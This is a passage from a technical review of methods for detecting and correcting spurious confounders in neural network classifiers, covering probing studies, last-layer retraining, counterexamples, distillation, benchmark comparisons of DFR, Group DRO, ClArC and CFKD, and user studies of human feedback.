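Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, followed both features through training. Their inputs were strings of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the label was the product of ten entries and the confounder was the product of four others. The network had a single hidden layer of 100 neurons and received new examples throughout. At intervals, they replaced its last layer with a linear classifier (in effect, a linear probe) trained on balanced data to predict one feature or the other.

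When the confounder matched the label in 90% of the examples, the network learned the confounder first and the core feature later. The probe could still detect the confounder after much more training, even with a penalty on large weights. When the confounder matched the label in only 60% of the examples, it gradually faded as the network learned the core feature. Almost all neurons that had specialised in the confounder stayed specialised in it, while others learned the core feature. This resembles the separate subnetworks for which LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence.

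A small formula shows why the confounder can survive. Suppose that the score for the correct class is γ_c from the core feature, plus γ_s when the confounder matches the label or minus γ_s when it doesn't. If it matches in a share q of the examples, the average label loss is

−q log σ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − q) log σ(γ_c − γ_s)

where σ converts a score into a probability. With q = 0.9 and nothing learned about the core feature (γ_c = 0), the loss is lowest at γ_s = log 9, or 2.20. Once γ_c reaches 5, the best value is 1.11. The network then classifies every example correctly, with a probability of 99.8% when the confounder matches and 98.0% when it doesn't. It still has a lower loss with the confounder than without it.

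For any fixed γ_c, solving the formula gives a best γ_s of at least half of log 9, or about 1.10. Qiu and colleagues instead write that γ_s goes to zero as γ_c grows without limit. On balanced data (q = 0.5), the best γ_s is zero for every γ_c.

The formula concerns only the output. Counterexamples and input-gradient penalties also act through the output, by changing how it should depend on the confounder. Once the last layer ignores the confounder, neither method does much to remove it from the earlier layers.

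### Correcting only the last layer

Some corrections work without changing the representation. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson took networks that relied on a confounder, froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on balanced data. This method, DFR, is one that Bender and colleagues compared with CFKD. According to Qiu and colleagues, this work and a 2022 study by Izmailov and colleagues found that ordinary training learns the core feature as long as the confounder is not perfectly correlated with the label. Retraining the last layer was enough to match the best methods on many standard tests.

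The retrained network's inner layers are identical to those of the confounded network, so good predictions after a correction are not evidence that the representation has changed.

Qiu and colleagues found that the retraining sharply reduced the weights on neurons that had specialised in the confounder, relative to the weights on the core neurons. Neurons in image networks are harder to classify, so the researchers trained two separate last layers, one to predict the core feature and one to predict the confounder. Very few neurons had large weights in both. The last layer can therefore drop the confounder without losing much of the core feature, at least when different neurons encode the two. Retraining on the original confounded data also helped, provided that a strong penalty pushed most of the weights to zero.

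DFR fails if the earlier layers never learned a usable core feature, or if there are too few rare examples to find it. In Bender and colleagues' comparison, DFR stayed close to chance on the Square and Smiling data.

Freezing layers during correction leaves their representations unchanged, so they resemble those of a reference model exactly as much as they did before. This applies to DFR, which uses balanced data instead of a person's feedback, and to feedback methods that freeze layers, such as RR-ClArC.

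### How close do counterexamples come?

Counterexamples can change every layer. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared their effect with an unusually close reference, the same network before it was trained on the confounder. They trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, saved a copy, and then continued training with a faint 4×4 patch in the corner of every car picture. To measure the network's dependence on the patch, they added it to 9,000 test pictures of other things. This changed 1.2% of the saved copy's predictions and 33.5% of the biased network's. The biased network also recognised only 48.3% of cars without a patch.

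To correct the networks, they continued training with a few added pictures. About half were patched pictures of things other than cars, with their true labels, and the rest were cars without a patch. A control used the same pictures with no patches. The table shows the percentage of predictions that the patch still changed, averaged over five networks.

| Added pictures | With patches | Same pictures, no patches |
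|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 24.8 |
| 200 | 5.8 | 25.7 |
| Saved copy, before the bias | 1.2 | – |

Ordinary further training removed about a quarter of the model's dependence on the patch, and adding more unpatched pictures didn't help. Adding patched pictures reduced the dependence much further, so the content of the correction mattered. With 50 added pictures, accuracy on cars rose to 80.5%. But even with 200, the patch changed almost five times as many predictions as it did in the saved copy.

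The corrected network and its reference therefore still behave differently. Zhang and colleagues measured only predictions, so their experiment can't show where in the network the difference lies. The inner layers might still detect the patch as strongly as before, with the last layer giving it less weight, or they might detect it less strongly.

### Blocked or removed?

Probes and sensitivity together can distinguish these two possibilities. Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) used both measures on corrected text classifiers in *When Prompts Interact*. They adapted GPT-2, a small language model, to a task by prompt tuning, which meant freezing its weights and training 100 vectors that the model receives before the text.

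Their correction first trains the vectors to predict the label. It then calculates how the vectors would have to change to predict the confounder, and uses that change to counteract the confounder. A coefficient λ sets the strength of the correction. This method requires a label for the confounder on every training text, which is more than most forms of human feedback provide. In the training data, the positive label was five times as common in texts with the confounder as in texts without it, or the reverse.

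Sheng and colleagues define sensitivity as

|W · (m₁ − m₀)|

where m₁ and m₀ are the average activations for texts with and without the confounder, and W is the difference between the output weights of the two classes. The result can be near zero either because the averages are close together or because W gives their difference no weight. A probe for the confounder separates the two cases. If the probe still succeeds, the output is ignoring something that the layer contains.

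On two of the five datasets, SHAC (clinical notes) and a set of hate-speech posts, the probe stayed accurate at every λ while sensitivity fell at extreme values, so the correction seems to have kept the confounder from influencing the output. On MIMIC, another clinical collection, both measures fell, as they would if the correction had removed the confounder from the representation. Results on Civil Comments and Amazon Reviews were in between. The same method may therefore have different effects inside the model depending on the data, although Sheng and colleagues say that their analysis does not uniquely identify the mechanism.

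The evidence that the confounder was removed is weaker. The probe received only the 50 directions in which the activations vary most, so it could have missed a confounder that had shrunk without disappearing, like the 0.3s in the worked example. The corrected classifiers also did poorly on the MIMIC task. When the correlation was reversed at test time, their area under the precision-recall curve was 0.44 in one training setting and 0.51 in the other. Random guessing would score about 0.5, since half of the test labels were positive. The correction may have damaged valid information along with the confounder.

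### When the confounder changes sides

A corrected model can also keep using the confounder, but with the opposite effect. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) found a case of this in classifiers of toxic comments. They kept the inner layers of each BERT model and fitted a new last layer with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. For toxic comments, this lowered accuracy only from 83.3% to 82.5%, and the five features with the largest weights were enough for 82.3%. A person can inspect these five features using a word cloud of the words that activate each one.

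The names of religions, nationalities and other groups made up 27% of the word clouds for the toxic features in a model known to treat such names as signs of toxicity. In a second model, trained with the aim of removing this bias, group names no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for the non-toxic features. Adding "christianity" to three toxic comments lowered their toxicity scores from 0.52 to 0.49, from 0.52 to 0.48 and from 0.51 to 0.45. All three fell below the 0.5 threshold, so the model classified them as non-toxic.

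These comments were already close to the threshold, and the new last layer may weight the features differently from the original one. Still, Wong and colleagues show that the debiased model's inner layers encoded group names in a form that a last layer could use as evidence.

Neither CKA nor Sheng and colleagues' sensitivity score would detect such a reversal, because the layers (c, s) and (c, −s) have a CKA of 1 and the sensitivity score discards the sign. To detect it, testers have to add the confounder and record which way the output moves. By contrast, Kennedy and colleagues' explanation penalty squares each group name's contribution, so it discourages reversed use as much as the original use.

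Zhang and colleagues' correction could also encourage a reversal. Every patched picture they added showed something other than a car, so within the added pictures the patch was perfect evidence against "car". Their measure would mostly miss this effect because it counts changed predictions only on pictures without cars, which the network would rarely classify as cars anyway. Randomised copies like CAIPI's avoid the problem because the altered value no longer indicates any class.

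### Training the inner layers to match a clean teacher

If correcting the output leaves the inner layers free to keep the confounder, an alternative is to train those layers directly. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, do this with a teacher, a network trained on a small set of images that someone has selected to be free of the confounder. The student trains on a larger, confounded set. Its loss is

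L = L_label + Σᵢ D(pᵢ, qᵢ)

For each layer i, a linear probe predicts the disease from the student's activations, giving probabilities pᵢ, and another does the same from the teacher's activations, giving qᵢ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as pᵢ and qᵢ differ more. The sum also includes the final outputs.

Boland and colleagues first examined how a confounder affects the layers of an uncorrected ResNet-18. The network was trained to detect a collapsed lung in X-rays from the CheXpert collection, and every diseased image in the training data carried an artificial confounder. They measured confidence at each layer by how far its probe moved from 50%. Faint noise over the whole image made the network far more confident than a clean one in the earliest layers, while most of the excess confidence from a small square appeared in later layers. Comparing only one layer could therefore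 miss the confounder's main effect.

For the correction, the teacher used 20% of the images and the student used the remaining 80%. The table shows the gap in sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that the network finds) between test images where the confounder follows its training pattern and test images where it does not. A gap of zero would mean that the confounder makes no difference to sensitivity.

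| Training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Match the teacher's final output only | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Match five inner layers as well | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Match all 17 inner layers as well | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Trained on clean images | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Matching only the final output left most of the gap for the noise and the fixed square, but matching the inner layers nearly closed it for both squares. On test images with the confounder equally common in both classes, the student's AUC was also close to that of the network trained on clean images (0.69 vs. 0.71 for noise, 0.75 vs. 0.76 for the fixed square).

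The student may have done well without its representation becoming like the teacher's, because the loss compares disease probabilities, not activations. In the worked example, a disease probe on either layer would use only c, so the student could match the teacher's probabilities perfectly and still encode s.

Boland and colleagues also tried dropping the clean teacher model and instead pushing every inner probe towards equal probabilities. This reduced the gap to 0.35 for noise, 0.11 for the fixed square and 0.14 for the moving one. Much of the reduction therefore came from making the inner layers less confident. The teacher mainly improved the diagnosis. For the fixed square, AUC was 0.75 with the teacher and 0.68 without it.

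### Does the representation need to match?

A reference model is not always the right target, because its layers may also encode the confounder, particularly the early ones, which respond to edges and brightness wherever they occur. A fair test is whether a corrected network encodes the confounder more strongly than reference models do, which above-chance probe accuracy alone doesn't show.

A reference model can handle the confounder worse than a corrected network. When Boland and colleagues added noise to test images from the ISIC collection of skin photographs, their clean network had a sensitivity gap of 0.41 and its AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.75. Its training images had not contained this noise, so it had not learned to ignore it. The student, which had trained on noisy images with the teacher's guidance, had a gap of only 0.07. Nauta and colleagues saw a similar weakness in networks trained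 on skin photographs with the coloured patches erased. A better reference for judging a correction is a network trained on images where the confounder appears at random with respect to the label.

A leftover confounder is mainly a risk when someone attaches a new last layer and trains it on data where the same confounder predicts the new label. The formula from Qiu and colleagues' analysis suggests that this training would bring the dependence back. When nothing has been learned yet about the new task's core feature, the loss is lowest at a large γ_s. Because the frozen layers already compute the confounder, training would only have to raise one set of weights.

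### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the inner layers of a deep network corrected by human feedback with those of reference models. Teso and Kersting compared weights, but only in linear classifiers. Zhang and colleagues had well-matched reference networks but measured only their predictions. Sheng and colleagues examined the internals of corrected models but did not compare them with clean ones. Boland and colleagues compared clean and confounded networks layer by layer, but the confounded networks had not been corrected.

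The decoy Fashion-MNIST data would suit such an experiment, which would need these groups of networks, each with perhaps ten sets of random starting weights:

- uncorrected networks, trained with shades that indicate the class
- networks corrected with an explanation penalty, with counterexamples or with a penalty on a concept direction
- networks given the same corrections with meaningless marks
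- reference models trained on squares of random shade

Starting all the groups from the same weights would remove some of the differences unrelated to the confounder. Some networks should be corrected from the first training step and others only after they have learned the confounder. A network that never relied on the shade may have little to erase, while one corrected late may keep its shade detector, as the networks of Qiu and colleagues did.

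The test images would have squares of random shade, and the researcher would also repaint the square in each image without changing the clothing. At every layer, the researcher would measure how accurately a probe reads the shade, how much the activations change when the square is repainted, how sensitive the output is to that change, and the CKA with the reference models. The reference models' CKA with each other would be the baseline. Probing an untrained network would show how well a probe can read the shade before any learning.

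If feedback only blocks the confounder from affecting the output, the probe should detect the shade as easily in the corrected networks as in the uncorrected ones, up to the layer where the output stops responding to it. If feedback removes the confounder from the representations, the probe's results on the corrected networks should fall within the range for the reference models at every layer.

A final step could test whether the remaining difference matters in practice. The researcher would freeze each network, attach a new last layer and train only that layer on a new task, such as separating shoes from other items, with the shade again indicating the class. If the corrected networks learn to use the shade faster than the reference models, the confounder they retained is a risk for anyone who builds on them.

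## How well do these methods work on real data and against the alternatives?

In most experiments so far, researchers added the confounder themselves, so they could change it and retest the corrected model. This is rarely possible with real datasets. Their test images usually contain the same confounder, so a successful correction can lower the test score.

### Diseased leaves and tagged horses

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) corrected a network that classified sugar beet leaves as healthy or infected with a fungus. They cut small discs from the leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient gel) and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many wavelengths for each pixel, including invisible ones. The network's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on the two classes) was 99%, which was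 suspicious because only about half of the infected discs had visible spots. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network recognised infected samples by the agar, which reflected light differently under healthy and infected leaves.

A plant physiologist examined the predictions and maps and decided that the background is never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers turned this rule into a mask for each image and retrained the network with a penalty on its Grad-CAM maps. They had no test images without the confounder, so they made some by replacing the background with a uniform value. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent.

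| Background in the test images | No correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 95 |
| Average of all backgrounds | 81 | 87 |
| Average of all whole images | 50 | 82 |

The corrected network scored four points lower than the uncorrected one on the original images but 32 points higher in the last row, where the uncorrected network did no better than chance. The corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. It may still have relied slightly on the agar, or the uniform background may have hurt its performance by being unfamiliar.

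The same correction failed on ordinary colour versions of the images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the network kept using the background at every penalty coefficient Schramowski and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 1000. They point out that the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which the colour images lack. This fits the linear example, where weight moves to the core feature only if that feature can predict the labels on its own.

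The researchers also corrected a network on photographs of horses, cats, birds, dogs and buses from PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection. Some of the horse photographs have a source tag in the corner, but none of the photographs in the other classes do. After training with masks of the tag, the network's heat maps no longer highlighted it, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%.

Such a fall in accuracy can mean that the correction worked. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test images are horses with a tag. A network that recognises all of these by the tag and gets 75% of the other images right scores 77.5%. If a correction makes it ignore the tag, and it then gets 75% of the tagged horses right too, its score drops to 75%. It is no worse at recognising horses without a tag, and it no longer mistakes a cat for a horse because of a tag.

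But a penalty that damages valid features also lowers the score. The five points correspond to about 39 of the 782 test images, and one can't tell from the overall accuracy whether these were tagged horses or buses. A tester could find out by removing the tags or adding them to images of other classes. Schramowski and colleagues report no such test for the photographs, so their evidence from the leaves is much stronger.

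### Gender classification

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) compared RRR, CAIPI's counterexamples and a combination of the two. They chose 1,830 COCO photographs that each show one person and labelled half male and half female. A program gave the feedback by marking everything outside COCO's outline of the person as irrelevant. It corrected five images in each round.

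The table shows selected results from the 22 corrected settings. Overlap measures how well the heat map matches the outline, from 0 to 1. The last column gives the percentage of all errors that concerned women.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Overlap | Women's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.6 | 0.32 | 53.8 |
| CAIPI, most accurate setting | 75.4 | 0.34 | 52.8 |
| CAIPI, setting with the best overlap | 66.1 | 0.50 | 52.0 |
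| RRR, most accurate setting | 72.4 | 0.36 | 53.0 |
| Combination, most accurate setting | 74.9 | 0.46 | 53.2 |

The combination gave the best compromise, with much better overlap and no loss of accuracy. CAIPI's gain of 0.8 points is about two of the 257 test images.

Satriani and colleagues interpret the more even division of errors as a sign of greater fairness. But in the setting with the best overlap, the network made more errors on both groups. Misclassified women rose from 13.7% to 17.6% of the test images, and misclassified men from 11.7% to 16.3%. No test used changed backgrounds, so we can't tell whether the lower accuracy reflects less use of the background, as it did for the leaves, or just a worse classifier. The outlines also include clothing, so this feedback could not reduce the network's reliance on stereotypes about clothes.

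Corrections usually worked better on images the network had classified correctly and confidently than on images with uncertain predictions. Active learning normally selects the uncertain ones, but a network that relies on a confounder tends to be confident, so checking its confident predictions is a good way to find those made for the wrong reasons.

### Finding the confounder in medical data

A person can only correct a confounder after noticing it and finding examples. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, automate parts of this work. They tested their pipeline on skin photographs, endoscopic images of the gut, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity):

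1. A program groups images that the network seems to classify for similar reasons, or groups internal features that it uses similarly. A person inspects the unusual groups and decides whether they show a confounder.
2. The program fits a concept activation vector (CAV) to the examples found so far and ranks the other images by how far their activations lie along it.
3. The person checks the highest-ranked images and corrects their labels. The program refits the vector, and the two steps repeat.
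4. The program traces the vector back to the pixels to produce a mask.
5. The developer uses the labels or masks to correct the network, then tests it again.

The ranking revealed rulers in skin photographs and pacemakers in X-rays that the existing labels had missed. The automatic masks were less reliable. When the researchers added a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, the masks covered only its border because the networks responded only to the border. The search in step 1 can also miss a dominant confounder, because a feature that affects most images of a class does not look unusual.

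In the main test of the corrections, the researchers inserted confounders into one class of each dataset. Every method tested improved accuracy on images with the confounder. With R-ClArC, which edits activations only when it detects the confounder, a ResNet50 scored 97% on clean gut images and 92% on those with an added time stamp. On X-rays, it scored 81% on clean images and 76% on artificially brightened ones. A large gap remained on skin photographs, where accuracy was 87% on clean images and 60% on those with an added black circle.

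### Rivals that need no explanations

Two popular alternatives use group labels, which record the class of each image and whether it contains the confounder.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so eight rare images among 800 have little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead aims to minimise the average loss of whichever group has the highest. The usual algorithm trains on all groups but gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. It also adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a constant, because networks tend to do worse on new images from small groups. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 images and 0.05 for a group of 392.

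Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the rare images, because their training loss then falls to almost zero even though the network still uses the confounder on new images. Group DRO therefore needs strong weight decay or early stopping.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer, needs a set with the same number of images from each group, so the smallest group limits the size of the set. With four groups and eight images in the smallest, DFR can use only 32 images, preferably ones the network has not already trained on.

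Group DRO and DFR both require someone to notice the confounder and record which images contain it. Group DRO needs these labels for all training and validation images, while DFR needs them only for the balanced set and the validation images. The ClArC methods, which work with a concept direction, need the same kind of label for a representative sample. Anyone with a fully labelled dataset could therefore use Group DRO or DFR instead of ClArC, as long as no group is empty.

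### Five methods with very few rare examples

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares Group DRO and DFR with P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD, which generates altered images and has a teacher judge them. It uses the five datasets from Bender and colleagues' 2025 study of CFKD.

The study is not an independent test of CFKD, because Bender introduced the method with colleagues in 2023 and Delzer co-wrote the 2025 study. The study's average group accuracies for CFKD also match the 2025 results to the first decimal place on all five datasets, so these figures probably come from the same runs. The study adds more versions of the datasets, results for Group DRO and P-ClArC, and tests with inferred group labels.

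Every dataset except Follicles had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In one version, the confounder matched the class in 98% of the images, which left two rare groups with eight training images and two validation images each. In the other version, the confounder was evenly split in one class and almost always had the same value in the other, which left one rare group. Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 on each dataset and applied all five corrections to it. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent when the methods that need group labels are given correct ones.

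| Dataset | No correction | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Square, two rare groups | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Square, one rare group | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Smiling, one rare group | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 65.4 | 84.4 |
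| Blond, two rare groups | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Blond, one rare group | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, two rare groups | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, one rare group | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Mean of the nine rows | 22.3 | 35.8 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 60.5 | 63.4 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that CFKD was the most consistent method. It had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and the second highest on two. Its lead was smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it came first on four datasets and RR-ClArC came first on three. Delzer and Bender also conclude that methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. This is true of CFKD and RR-ClArC, but P-ClArC had almost the same mean worst-group accuracy as Group DRO, which doesn't use explanations.

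CFKD's clear failure was on Camelyon17 with one rare group, where it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find the cause because, although the altered tissue images looked plausible to them, they lacked the expertise to judge whether the changes were medically correct.

The conditions were not equal for all methods. CFKD again had the advantage of an oracle trained on balanced data. DFR had no new images for its balanced set, so it had to reuse training images, which the network had usually memorised. This left almost no loss to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network still misclassified some of them, DFR achieved the best worst-group accuracy of all the methods. Group DRO is normally used to train a network from the start, but here it had to correct a trained one.

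### When people don't have the group labels

Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels inferred by Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy calculates a heat map for each image, at the input or an inner layer, and groups similar maps. A person then decides which groups show the confounder. Automatic grouping rarely produced usable labels, so the researchers plotted each heat map as a point in two dimensions and drew the group boundaries by hand.

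Even so, they obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. In one version of Smiling, SpRAy placed 30 images in a rare group, and only 20% of them belonged there. It sometimes found other features instead of the intended confounder, such as a black bar in some of the Camelyon17 images or the background colour in Blond. These may be real confounders, but the researchers had no labels to test this. They also knew what to look for, which most developers would not.

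Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy with correct labels, then with inferred labels.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, two rare groups | 4.8 / 5.0 | 50.3 / 49.0 | 37.3 / 39.7 | 53.6 / 75.2 |
| Square, one rare group | 50.0 / 45.2 | 58.8 / 56.0 | 63.0 / 32.2 | 81.0 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 34.1 / 18.8 | 4.8 / 40.8 | 27.6 / 34.6 | 32.6 / 12.6 |
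| Camelyon17, one rare group | 60.5 / 57.5 | 75.6 / 38.6 | 65.3 / 32.2 | 54.9 / 34.7 |
| Follicles | 70.8 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 59.3 | 66.7 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 45.8 |

Poor labels can't explain all of these changes. On Square with one rare group, the inferred labels were at least 98% correct in every group, yet P-ClArC's result fell by 31 points. With two rare groups, RR-ClArC's result rose by 22 points. Changes of this size exceed many of the differences between methods in the main comparison, so the exact ranking there is unreliable.

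### Why tuning fails

Delzer and Bender attribute much of this variation to the choice of settings. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC each have several, including the layer to correct and the type of concept vector. The researchers tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images.

If a rare group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right on 30% of such images in general has a 9% chance of getting both right. Trying more settings makes a perfect score by chance more likely, and if a developer tries 50 independent settings of this quality, about four or five will probably score 100% on that group.

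On Blond with one rare group, P-ClArC's validation score was highest when it corrected the first layer, but its test score was highest when it corrected the sixth. On Smiling with inferred labels, one of RR-ClArC's 20 highest-ranked settings would have done about as well as the best network trained with correct labels, but the mislabelled validation images led to the choice of a worse one. Its average group accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 68.7% when the labels were correct.

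Group DRO and DFR were less affected because they had few settings to choose. CFKD mostly ran with default settings and decided when to stop using feedback accuracy, the share of alterations that the teacher accepts as valid. It therefore did not need rare validation images, but in this study it relied instead on the balanced data used to train the oracle.

### Choosing a method

For a local artefact such as a patch or a source tag, a mask is usually enough. Counterexamples are a good first choice if someone can insert the artefact convincingly into images of every class, because they need no penalty coefficient. An explanation penalty is better if editing would leave traces or cover the core feature. Delzer and Bender tested neither approach, so their results don't show how either compares with Group DRO or DFR.

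RR-ClArC is the most promising method for a diffuse cue, such as a colour cast or brightness, when labelled examples are available. It did best on Camelyon17 with two rare groups, where the confounder was the tint of each hospital's images. CFKD is an alternative if a generator can change the cue realistically and someone can judge the results. In a specialised field such as pathology, that person has to be an expert.

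If group labels are already available and each rare group has hundreds of images, DFR is worth trying first because it takes minutes, needs little tuning, and worked well under these conditions in earlier studies. Group DRO takes longer but can also change the inner layers. With only a handful of rare images, DFR has too little data to learn from. In that case, RR-ClArC did better on average than Group DRO, but it is hard to tune without a reliable validation set.

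CFKD was the only one of the five methods that could run without any labels, but its strong results come from an oracle, not a human teacher. With the ranking procedure of Pahde and colleagues, a person can instead start with a few examples of the confounder and label the rest with much less effort.

Whichever method a developer chooses, some of the labelling effort should go into validation images from rare groups. The standard error of a group's measured accuracy can be as high as 35 percentage points with two images, but is at most 5 with 100.

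## How much feedback is needed, and what do people miss?

A few dozen masks, drawn by a program, were enough for the input-gradient penalty (RRR) to work on the decoy data. Most of the experiments so far used a program or a second network in place of a person, so they measure what a method can do with near-perfect feedback. They can't show whether a person would notice the confounder or how often experts would disagree about it. They also leave out the mistakes people make, especially after an hour of marking images. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues observe that most research on explanatory interactive learning has focused on algorithms rather than human factors.

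### Correcting explanations under time pressure

Pesenti and colleagues ran two experiments on whether the order in which people see good and bad explanations affects their corrections. Participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly marked where a classifier had found the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. The classifier didn't exist, so the researchers could decide which boxes were wrong.

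In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes they were shown were correct. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. The order had almost no effect on the quality of the corrections, as the final boxes covered 75% or 76% of the face in all three groups. The difficulty of the photograph had a much larger effect. The final boxes covered 88% of the face on easy photographs and 62% on difficult ones.

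The timing of the errors had one small effect on how far people went along with the classifier. When a difficult photograph had a wrong box, the final boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the wrong one by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Seeing errors early may have taught people to rely less on the classifier.

In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed the classifier had been updated between them. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were right, depending on the group. The second session was identical for everyone, and the final boxes covered 78% of the face in every group. People did worse when the box they started from was wrong, by 16 points in the group that had seen an apparent improvement and by 15 and 13 points in the others. The first experiment showed a different pattern, and Pesenti and colleagues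 think the differences in both experiments could be noise.

Judging by the earlier tests with incomplete masks, errors of this size would probably do little harm to RRR but could matter more for counterexamples. The participants already knew the face was the right evidence, though, so they never had to decide which features were valid. Forty photographs also took at most four minutes, which is too short to reveal much about fatigue.

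A user's impression that a correction worked is poor evidence that it did, because making corrections can itself change what people think of a model. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, used a similar simulated task. People who adjusted boxes trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only marked its classifications as right or wrong. It made no difference whether they believed their feedback was updating the system. All groups thought the system got worse over time, although its accuracy was constant. In two further experiments, people adjusted lists of words that indicated a text's topic, which is more a matter of opinion. Adjusting the words didn't lower trust, and participants thought the system's accuracy had improved, although it was again constant.

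### Noticing a confounder nobody mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a confounder that the user doesn't already suspect. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to assess dog-breed classifiers. Some classifiers were sound and others relied on an artificial signal. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals.

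Participants saw predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: a gradient heat map, TCAV scores for a list of concepts, or the training images that most influenced the prediction. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
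|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the faulty model. Heat maps and TCAV lowered its rating, but only to the middle of the scale. With a warning, only people who saw TCAV scores rejected it. The warning also made some people more doubtful about the sound model, so part of its effect may have come from general suspicion. TCAV can only test concepts that someone has supplied, so it is more useful for confirming a suspected problem than for discovering a new one.

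Adebayo and colleagues also scored the heat maps directly, by how closely each matched an ideal map that highlighted only an artificial tag, with 1 being a perfect match. For dog breeds, the input-gradient maps scored 0.71 in the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 in a network that did not. Someone who marked whatever these maps highlighted would often correct a fault that wasn't there. When the confounder was a blurred background, none of the heat-map methods reliably revealed it.

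This result is less hopeful than Teso and Kersting's, in which explanations helped students spot a faulty learner, but those students saw images of only nine pixels. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation detect unknown confounders, and concludes that some may be effective. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to recognise it.

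### Choosing from a list of concepts

People recognise a confounder more easily when its name appears on a short list. A concept bottleneck model scores an image for named concepts, such as "whiskers" or "snow", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) use concept directions to convert an existing network into such a model, much as Yan and colleagues did for skin photographs.

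In one study, 30 volunteers, mostly machine learning researchers and practitioners, edited models in nine scenarios. In one scenario, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat, while the test pictures of keyboards had no cats. The volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to remove. They didn't know what the confounder was and saw no accuracy figures until the end. The table gives accuracy on the affected class, averaged over the scenarios.

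| Edit | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0 |
| Random concepts removed | 60.4 |
| Concepts removed by people | 71.9 |
| Concepts removed by a program using test data | 74.0 |
| Model fine-tuned on test-type data | 82.4 |

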